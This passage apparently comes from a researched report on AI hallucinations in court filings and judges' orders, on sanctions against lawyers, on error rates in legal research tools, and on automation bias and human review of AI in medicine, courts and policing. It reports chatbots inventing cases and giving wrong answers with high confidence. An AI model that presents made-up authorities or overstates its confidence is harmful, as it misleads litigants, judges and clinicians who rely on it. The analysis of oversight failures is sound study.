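The city's lead lawyer argued that the briefs had stated the law correctly even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave no credit for this, agreeing with another court that such a result was a "stroke of pure luck". A reader who cannot look up a cited case must redo the research to find out whether the law is stated correctly.

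Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case, fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each, and barred the two lead lawyers from the district for two years. The court had already cancelled the trial, due to start in March 2026. Withers and the city had 60 days to find new lawyers, and Withers's case would end unless he found one or chose to represent himself. Aycock acknowledged that this could cause the clients hardship. In March, two months after apologising at a hearing, Withers's lead lawyer had filed two more documents containing nonexistent cases and statutes, this time in a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

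Federal appeals courts have imposed heavier penalties. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a dispute over a fireworks show in Tennessee, the Sixth Circuit ordered two lawyers to supply a Westlaw or Lexis copy of every authority they had cited, according to its opinion. In March 2026 the court fined each of them $15,000 and made them pay their opponents' legal fees and double costs, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees, Double Costs* (2026). The law firm Steptoe reports that in June the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers whose side had defended invented cases and quotations as typing errors.

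When a lawyer files false citations, the client can lose more than the lawyer does. In February 2026, a New York federal judge ruled against the company Affable Avenue in a trademark lawsuit without a trial because its lawyer had repeatedly filed false citations. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) quotes the judge's conclusion that the lawyer "has not, and apparently cannot, learn from his mistakes".

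### Errors in judges' orders

A false statement in a brief is only an argument unless a judge accepts it, but when a court order contains one, people have to obey the order until a court corrects it.

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with AI. One was an order by Judge Henry Wingate that temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted the state law and referred to four people who did not appear in the case.

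The state's lawyers asked for a correction, and Wingate replaced the order three days after issuing it. In a letter that October, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help write an early draft, which the court then published without the usual review. Wingate maintained that the mistakes did not affect the core legal reasoning or the outcome. A second clerk must now review every draft, and staff attach a printed copy of each case the draft cites.

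The other ruling, by Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey, allowed investors to continue a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. It misquoted the defendants and quoted words that the cited decisions did not contain. It also said that other courts had refused to dismiss similar lawsuits when those courts had dismissed them. This error was serious because Neals was deciding whether to dismiss the CorMedix suit.

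CorMedix's lawyers found the mistakes. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that the court had released the decision by mistake. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that a corrected opinion in late August again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. Neals has since banned clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions, according to the committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

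Lawyers for the people affected read both rulings closely and objected within weeks. A more recent error, in the case of Hannah Payne, went further. Payne, who is serving life plus 13 years in Georgia for murder and other crimes, asked for a new trial. A prosecutor used AI to write the state's briefs opposing the request and a proposed order rejecting it. The trial judge issued an order based largely on that draft in September 2025.

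The order contained at least nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point, and the prosecutor later admitted that the briefs contained others. The Georgia Supreme Court asked about the citations when it heard Payne's appeal in March 2026. In May it cancelled the order and told the trial court to write a new one without a draft from either side. It also suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. In *Payne v. State*, Justice Land (2026) wrote that the filings had "sidetracked" the court from deciding the appeal. The court did not decide whether Payne should get a new trial, so Payne had to wait for the trial court to rule on that request again.

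In 2025 an appeal court stopped a trial judge's order that relied on fake cases. The legal writer Joe Patrice, whom Willison (2025) quotes, had expected that a busy judge would eventually sign one side's draft order after an opponent without a lawyer failed to spot the fake cases in it.

Experienced judges can come close to making the same mistake. Michael Wilner, a retired judge handling part of an insurance dispute in California, admitted that he "almost" put invented citations into an order, according to Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025). The lawyers had used Google Gemini and two legal research products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. After Wilner questioned two citations, they filed a revised brief that still contained six AI-generated errors, according to Charlotin's database. Their firms had to pay $31,100.

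### Research tools sold as reliable

Lawyers who distrust ChatGPT may turn to products that search a legal database before answering, some of which vendors have advertised as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination Free?*, a 2025 paper by Varun Magesh and colleagues, tested that claim using products from 2024. It found many hallucinations in Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, Ask Practical Law AI and the general model GPT-4, according to Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* UNC Law Library reports hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal tools that use retrieval.

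Even the lower figure is high for a tool that a lawyer might use many times on one brief. If each answer has a 17% chance of containing a hallucination and errors are independent, a lawyer who asks ten questions has an 84% chance of getting at least one such answer. If the rate were 2% per answer, the chance would still be 18%.

The products have changed since 2024, so these rates may no longer apply. Court orders show that newer versions still make errors. In April 2026, in *United States v. Farris*, the Sixth Circuit dealt with a lawyer who admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the court wrote that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Such orders cannot show which product is safest, because a widely used tool will appear in more of them than a less widely used tool with the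 same error rate.

### Confident verdicts and occasional checks

John and colleagues tested three chatbots, none of them a specialist legal tool, on Indian contract law. The chatbots often gave no warning about low confidence, which would help a lawyer decide which answers to check. The table shows their verdicts on all 60 problems.

| | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Wrong verdicts with a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10 |
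|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 |

Meta AI gave a confidence rating of 9 or 10 to every verdict it got wrong, so a user who checked only its lower-rated answers would have caught none of its errors. ChatGPT was more accurate, but it also gave high confidence ratings to more than half of its wrong verdicts.

All three did worst on the ten problems about recent changes in the law. One concerned a buyer who hires someone else to complete a deal after the seller breaks the contract, then sues the seller for the cost. Indian law requires the buyer to give the seller at least 30 days' written notice before hiring someone else. Perplexity gave a nonexistent seven-day notice period instead. Meta AI rated its confidence at 10 out of 10 for an answer that overlooked the recall of the Supreme Court's 2022 judgment. A lawyer who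 checked only that the cited statute was real would have missed both errors.

John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. About 79% had come across an invented case from an AI tool, and 82% knew that submitting one to a court could be punished as contempt. Yet 52.6% said they only "sometimes" checked AI output against other sources, and 71% had no formal training in using AI ethically.

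Students who had encountered invented cases several times scored 4.2 out of 5 for how often they checked citations, compared with 2.8 for students who had never encountered one. The researchers suggest that being misled teaches students to check. But the difference could also arise because students who check more citations discover more fake cases. Some of the 21% who reported no invented cases may have used one without noticing. The students were a convenience sample and reported their own behaviour, so the percentages may not hold for Indian law students in general, let alone for practising lawyers.

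### What the number of cases can show

Charlotin's database listed 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, up from 1,455 in mid-May, or about five more a day. Vaquill counted 1,492 from the United States, including 885 that involved people representing themselves and 587 that involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

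The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. These figures are often mistaken for a count of sanctions, but some cases ended in a warning, and only 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. Of those 587 entries, 158 record a payment, with a median of $3,000. The figures also do not count individual errors. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

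The database also cannot show how likely an AI-assisted filing is to contain a false citation, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are or how many false citations go unnoticed. The hypothetical figures below show how the number of recorded cases could rise while that likelihood falls.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Filings with a false citation | 1,000 (1%) | 1,500 (0.5%) |
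| Filings that courts catch and write about | 200 (20%) | 600 (40%) |

The number of recorded cases triples, even though each filing is half as likely to contain a false citation. The count could also fall while the risk stayed the same, for example if judges grew tired of writing about invented cases and dealt with them informally.

More lawyers were probably citing nonexistent cases. Better detection is unlikely to explain most of the jump from 14 US lawyer cases to 207 in a single year, because checking whether a cited case exists was just as easy in 2024. Detection has probably improved, though. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, and Lexis is adding labels that explain what is wrong with each suspect citation. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

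Comparisons between groups need the same caution. Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Lawyers in small firms may have less time and fewer colleagues to check their work. But small firms make up much of the US legal profession, and large firms may catch more fabrications before filing. ChatGPT accounted for about half of the cases in which the court named a tool, but that could only reflect its having the most users.

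### Where errors are easy to find

Court filings are unusually easy to check because the law they cite is mostly published and the other side gains by exposing fake citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often find invented cases first, and describes a Texas brief in which the only real case was one the opponent had supplied. Checking can be expensive. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered one lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

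Errors about the facts of a case are harder for outsiders to find. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a 2026 appeal in which ChatGPT invented police testimony. A reader had to compare the brief with the trial record to find the error, because a search of published law would not have exposed it.

Much legal work never reaches a court. If a chatbot tells a tenant that the deadline for challenging an eviction has passed, and the tenant moves out, no opponent has a reason to correct the mistake and no judge will write about it. A lawyer's letter or a contract may also go unchallenged for years. The database therefore covers the part of legal work where people are most likely to notice an error.

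### People without lawyers

People representing themselves account for 59% of the US entries. Many cannot afford a lawyer or a subscription to a legal database, and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Even those who confirm that a case exists may struggle to tell whether it supports their argument.

Courts have responded very differently to false citations. According to Charlotin, a judge in Alberta, Canada, disregarded a self-represented litigant's false citations and imposed no costs. The Supreme Court of the Northern Mariana Islands, a US territory, permanently dismissed another litigant's appeal and declared the litigant vexatious, meaning someone who abuses the courts. Charlotin records that this litigant had repeatedly broken court rules, including by citing invented cases, so the citations were only part of the reason.

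A person without a lawyer is also less likely to notice an opponent's fake citations. CorMedix's lawyers could compare a ruling with the cases it cited, but someone facing a landlord or a former spouse alone may trust the other side's citations. If the judge trusts them too, a false citation may decide the case.

Chatbots may help some of these people, who might otherwise miss a deadline or fail to state a valid claim. Charlotin's database would not include them because it records only decisions about hallucinated material, so it cannot be used to compare how many people chatbots help with how many they mislead.

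## Why human review misses machine errors

Hospitals and courts usually rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes before they harm anyone. Sometimes nobody checks, as when the city's lawyer in *Withers* ignored the firm's policy on verifying research. But people also miss errors when they review the output. Researchers have measured how often this happens by knowingly giving professionals wrong advice.

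### Too much trust and too little

Researchers studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, long before today's AI systems. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military. The review attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks will spend less time checking a machine that is usually right.

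Relying on a machine is often sensible. Suppose a tool reads a certain kind of X-ray correctly 95% of the time and a junior doctor does so 80% of the time. If the doctor cannot tell which of the tool's readings are wrong, accepting all of them leads to 5 mistakes per 100 patients instead of 20, so trusting the tool is justified even though it is sometimes wrong. The doctor shows automation bias only when they accept a wrong reading despite having evidence that would have exposed the error, such as an earlier X-ray of the same patient.

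People can also make the opposite error and ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which physicians with AI did better than those without it, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

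Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to warnings after receiving too many false or unnecessary ones. At the University of Michigan's hospital, only about one in eight sepsis alerts from the first Epic model was correct. A nurse there who stopped reacting to them would usually have been right, but would have missed the patients whose alerts were correct. More accurate alerts should reduce this problem, but they also give staff more reason to accept an alert without checking it.

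Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Unlike automation bias, it affects people's work even when the machine is switched off.

### How a better machine can let more errors through

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people make poor backups for tasks they no longer perform. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that people keep only by using them, and operators get little practice once the machine does most of the work. They are also likely to need unusual skill when they take over, because machines tend to fail in unusual situations. Until then, they have to watch closely while almost nothing goes wrong, which people find very hard to do for long.

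Improving a machine could therefore make the combined system of machine and human reviewers less safe. In a simple model, the share of outputs that do harm equals the machine's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers miss. The figures below are hypothetical.

| | Machine's error rate | Errors that reviewers catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 10% | 80% | 2.0% |
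| New machine, equally careful reviewers | 4% | 80% | 0.8% |
| New machine, less careful reviewers | 4% | 40% | 2.4% |

The new machine does more harm only if reviewers become so much less careful that they catch fewer than half of its errors. Wu and colleagues argue that errors become harder to detect as medical AI becomes more capable, but they did not test this. Testing it would require giving similar reviewers the same tool with different error rates, but most experiments on wrong advice use a single rate.

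Some indirect evidence suggests that reviewers might catch fewer errors as models improve. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. A better model no longer makes the obvious mistakes, so those that remain may be harder to verify. For example, a legal tool that has stopped inventing cases may still misdescribe real ones.

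The model also leaves out the mistakes that reviewers add. Suppose the less careful reviewers in the last row wrongly overrule 2% of the new machine's correct outputs. That would add 1.9 percentage points to the error rate, bringing it to 4.3%, slightly worse than the machine's 4% without review.

### Giving clinicians wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, after seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggested ratings were right for the first 10 mammograms but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

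| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still got more than half of the ratings wrong. According to RSNA, the radiological society that publishes the journal, Dratsch was surprised that wrong suggestions affected even highly experienced readers.

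The table compares how radiologists did with right and wrong suggestions, but not how they did without any, so it cannot show how many of the mistakes they would have made anyway. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the later cases, which gave the radiologists more chances to become suspicious than a more accurate product would. Radiologists using such a product might be even less likely to notice a mistake.

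In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions, chest X-rays and laboratory results for patients with acute respiratory failure. They asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician assessed some cases without AI, to measure unaided performance, some with a reasonably accurate model and some with a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap that explained the model's output by showing which parts of the X-ray it had used.

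| | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes how the heatmaps provided as explanations could reveal that a model was relying on something irrelevant, such as low bone density. Clinicians could have taken that as a warning, but the explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. The study was too small to rule out a benefit of up to about 7 points.

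Biased predictions lowered accuracy nearly four times as much as standard predictions raised it. If those effects held in a hospital, using the model without explanations would improve accuracy overall only if less than about a fifth of its predictions were biased. Even then, the losses in accuracy could fall mainly on one group, such as patients over 80.

Doctors face a similar problem with language models. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked on six fictitious cases and were free to consult GPT-4o's suggestions. Researchers had inserted significant errors into one group's suggestions, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so it could not show whether the course helped.

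### Citations that make wrong answers convincing

An obvious way for a reviewer to tell good advice from bad is to check its sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how well this works with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions unaided, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that retrieves medical literature and cites it. The physicians judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answers.

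The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. They were selective in following CORA, switching to its answer 64% of the time when they had been wrong and it was right, and keeping their own 65% of the time when they had been right and it was wrong.

The second figure depended heavily on the citations. Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did.

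Trusting the citations was reasonable, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw a supporting citation and on 66% of the others. Relying on citations helped physicians correct their own mistakes, but it also led them to accept CORA's most convincing mistakes. The numbers are small, though, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers seemed well supported. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have judged the citations more generously.

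### Colonoscopy without the AI

Doctors performing a colonoscopy look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some use software that marks suspicious areas on the video. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients when using the software and 36.7% without it.

Zhou also reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of how well doctors work without such software once they have started using it. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 but still did some colonoscopies unaided. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

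The study was observational, and the patient groups before and after the change differed in sex ratio and sedation rate. The researchers adjusted for some differences, but others may remain. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal changes or other trends could explain the result. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

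A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With the software | After |
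|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before. But the estimates were uncertain enough that the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen to about 23%, a drop nearly as large as the one in Poland.

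Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. They also cite a study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on. The Polish doctors may have got into the habit of searching less widely, even on days without the software, rather than permanently lost skill. If so, they could recover after they stop using it.

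### Judges who overrule the score

Judges are often willing to disagree with a risk score. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied what happened when Virginia's courts adopted risk scores for sentencing. In an earlier version of the paper (2019), they reported that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones. Judges also departed from the recommendations in consistent ways, and the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

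Judges tended to be lenient towards young defendants. Youth is a strong predictor of reoffending and raises the score, but judges have traditionally considered young people less blameworthy. A judge who shortens a 19-year-old's sentence despite a high score may understand the prediction but think that punishment should depend on more than risk. Counting every such departure as a failure to take good advice would assume that risk is the only legitimate consideration.

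Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after a policy change, so other events could also have affected the sentences. Kosuke Imai and colleagues instead ran a randomised trial in Wisconsin, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). In a randomly chosen set of cases, a judge deciding whether to release people before trial saw scores and a recommendation from a risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment. Early results showed little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

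It is hard to tell whether a tool that advises judges on bail improves their decisions, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that uses random assignment to compare a judge alone, a judge with the tool and the tool alone. In the Wisconsin data, the tool's recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and the tool alone did worse than the judge.

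A judge may have information that the tool lacks. *Triage Score* (2026), which analyses a later trial in Utah, mentions defendants who need detoxification or a psychiatric evaluation. This may partly explain why the judges followed the scores less closely than the radiologists followed the suggested ratings. But the experiment with radiologists used deliberately wrong advice and the court studies used real scores, so the results do not show which profession is more prone to automation bias.

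### Face recognition leads treated as identifications

Police use face recognition to compare a picture of a suspect with a large collection of photographs. The search often returns a list of the closest faces, even when the suspect isn't in the collection. An investigator who treats the closest face as the suspect's may arrest an innocent person who looks similar.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. A search using a blurry image from the shop's security video had returned an old driving licence photo of Williams. The report of the match warned that it was only an investigative lead, not grounds for arrest. Detectives then showed six photographs to a security contractor, who had watched the video but not seen the theft in person, and the contractor chose Williams. Police held Williams for about 30 hours.

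The contractor's choice added very little to the evidence from the software's match. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so someone comparing photographs with the same video would be likely to choose him too. Phone records or an alibi would have been a better check because they do not depend on his appearance. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone because of a match alone, or put that person in a photo line-up unless other evidence links them to the crime.

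In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that many face recognition algorithms wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the people were Asian or Black as when they were White. The gap varied greatly between algorithms and was much smaller for some of the most accurate ones. Algorithms have improved since, but a lower overall error rate does not necessarily mean a smaller ratio between groups' error rates.

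Differences in false match rates between groups matter more when the collection being searched is larger. Suppose police search a million photographs for someone who is not among them, at a threshold where one comparison in a million produces a false match. They can expect one false match. For a group with ten times that rate, they can expect about ten in a collection of the same size.

Most people known to have been wrongly arrested in the US after a face recognition match are Black. Unequal error rates may have contributed, but so may how often police search for Black suspects and how many Black people are in police photo collections. The known arrests are too few to separate these causes, and other wrongful arrests have probably gone unreported.

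### Rules that require a human reviewer

Many laws and policies allow a government agency to use an algorithm as long as a person reviews its output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies require. He also argued that the policies give agencies a reason to adopt tools that would otherwise be unacceptable, because officials can say that a person makes the final decision.

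Suppose a benefits agency would accept wrong decisions in up to 1% of cases, and a tool is wrong in 10%. If officials assume that reviewers will catch nine in ten errors, the tool appears to meet the standard. But if reviewers catch only two in ten, 8% of decisions will be wrong. The agency might never have bought the tool without the rule requiring human review, so on Green's account the rule has made things worse.

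Green also objects that these policies move responsibility from the officials who chose the tool to the employees who use it. Others call this arrangement a moral crumple zone. Kroll and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI safety methods that leave users to spot and control the risks.

Defenders of human review can argue that it works when reviewers have enough time, evidence that does not come from the machine, and the authority to disagree. CorMedix's lawyers had all three, as well as a client who would benefit if they found errors, and they found them by comparing the court's ruling with the cases it cited. The contractor who picked out Williams had no independent evidence.

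But these conditions are not always enough. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues had the X-rays and laboratory results and were free to reject the model's prediction, yet the biased models still made them less accurate. Green's proposal allows for human review that works, but an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight is effective. The public could challenge both before the agency went ahead. The reply therefore counters the claim that human review always fails, but it doesn't counter Green's proposal that agencies should have to show that their review works.

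### Changing the reviewer's task

Telling reviewers to be careful probably achieves little if they do not know where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial of a more specific warning. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, both based on the average judgement of three other language models.

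The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a better result than Jabbour and colleagues found for heatmaps, possibly because a heatmap leaves the clinician to work out whether the model has made a mistake, while a red light signals the mistake directly.

The trial tested both kinds of warning together, so it cannot show which one helped. If the light accounted for most of the improvement, the gain came partly from a second machine check rather than from closer human scrutiny, and an error that all three models shared would still get a green light. Half of the cases also contained errors, so a warning was worth reading nearly every time. In a clinic where the light was green for 49 of 50 patients, doctors might stop checking the cases marked green.

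## The argument that these failures are sociotechnical

Whether a warning light helps a doctor depends on how often it is right, how busy the doctor is and what the hospital expects. Researchers call such a combination of people, organisations, rules and technology a sociotechnical system. The term came from research on coal mining.

In *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (1951), Eric Trist, of the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, studied British pits that had introduced new machinery. Small groups of miners had done the whole job of getting coal from a short stretch of the seam. The new method divided the job among three shifts along a much longer stretch, and most men did a single task. If one shift left its work unfinished, the next could not do its own. Miners blamed the other shifts and stayed off work, and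 output suffered. Trist and other colleagues later found pits that used similar machinery but let miners share the tasks among themselves, with better results.

People draw both a weak and a strong conclusion from research like this. The weak conclusion, which hardly anyone denies, is that social factors contribute to failures alongside technical ones. The strong conclusion is that examining the model alone, however thoroughly, cannot establish that an AI system is safe. A hospital that accepts the strong conclusion cannot treat a vendor's AUC as proof that a product is safe to use.

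### The strong argument and the cases

The argument for the strong thesis has four premises, one of which is that people set the standard of correct function. The developer of the care management score chose to predict spending, and tests against spending showed almost nothing wrong with the score. At the Mass General Brigham hospitals, one definition of sepsis yielded more than twice as many cases as another, so the model's error rate depended on which definition researchers chose. This premise matters less for invented court cases, which are wrong by any reasonable standard.

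The argument also assumes that an output harms someone only through a decision or action. Robert Williams, for example, spent about 30 hours in custody because detectives acted on a face recognition match. Most harms in medicine and law happen this way, but a chatbot that wrongly tells someone they have cancer can cause distress before anyone makes a decision or acts.

The evidence is strongest for the premise that the same model leads to different outcomes in different settings. Epic's second sepsis model ranked patients more accurately in emergency departments than in intensive care. The Thai eye clinics could not use about a fifth of their photographs. The chatbots that Bean and colleagues tested named the right conditions far more often than their users did. Reinmund and colleagues, who reviewed 22 long-term studies of machine learning in care, describe a tool that wrote medical histories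 for clinicians, who rarely received them because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them. The tool might have been useful in a clinic with more staff.

The remaining premise is that harm can occur even when every component meets its specification. The care management score worked as its developer specified, and hospitals used it as specified to enroll patients. In other cases a component does fail, as when Whisper added sentences that nobody had spoken.

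Together, the premises support the strong thesis, but they do not show that models are rarely at fault or that testing them is useless. Testing a model alone can reveal a danger, as the tests of Whisper did, but it cannot show that a deployment has no other dangers.

### Accidents without a broken part

Safety researchers reached similar conclusions long before hospitals used machine learning. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are tightly coupled and whose parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. A program that stops someone's benefits as soon as two records disagree is tightly coupled, whereas a sepsis alert is loosely coupled to treatment because a nurse can examine the patient first. Perrow thought society should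 abandon some systems with both features, including nuclear power.

The engineer Nancy Leveson is more optimistic. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Designers work out which states a system must never enter, then make sure that something or someone prevents them. *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which was normal, and the software treated it as a landing. The software then shut down the engines while the lander was still high above the ground, even though it and the legs had both worked as specified.

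Similarly, at the hospital that changed its troponin test, the test and the model each worked as designed but were no longer compatible. A rule requiring the laboratory to warn the model's developers before changing a test would have helped, but making the model more accurate on old data would not have.

An engineer could object that something did fail in both cases, because somebody should have written a better specification. That is true, and Floridi and colleagues make the same point about design errors. In an accident without component failure, every part meets its specification, but people may still have made mistakes. This matters because testing each part against its specification would not find a mistake in the specification itself.

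### Reliability and safety

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) applies Leveson's ideas to the 2025 International AI Safety Report. The report defines an AI system's safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that this confuses safety with reliability. One can assess a model's reliability in isolation, but safety depends on how the model, its users, their instructions and their surroundings work together.

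Dobbe argues that high reliability is not enough for safety, giving the example of accurate face recognition used by someone who wants to persecute a group. The harm in that example comes from misuse. The care management score is a better example because it shows that a reliable system can do harm even when everyone means well. A perfect forecast of spending would still have given sick Black patients too low a priority.

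High reliability is not necessary for safety either. Dobbe points out that airlines use AI weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong. Real-time measurements can correct a forecast, and pilots train for sudden weather changes, so a wrong forecast may cost money but rarely endangers anyone.

How reliable a model needs to be depends on what happens to its errors. Suppose the model's error rate is *e*, reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors, and every error they miss does harm. To keep the share of harmful outputs at or below *h*, a deployer needs

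*e* ≤ *h* / (1 − *c*).

If a clinic will accept a harmful error in one final note out of 1,000, and its clinicians catch 90% of these errors, up to 1% of draft notes can contain a harmful error. The limit falls to about 0.17% if they catch only 40%, and to 0.1% if nobody checks. High reliability is therefore necessary in some deployments, such as a chatbot that gives medical advice to someone at home alone.

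The formula also suggests an objection to the strong thesis. In this simple model, the share of harmful outputs cannot exceed the error rate *e*, so a low enough *e* would make the system safe whatever the reviewers did. But *e* is not a fixed property of the model, because it changes with the patients and with the definition of an error. Correct outputs can also do harm, since a doctor may misread a correct risk score, and the answer that led a man to eat sodium bromide may have been true.

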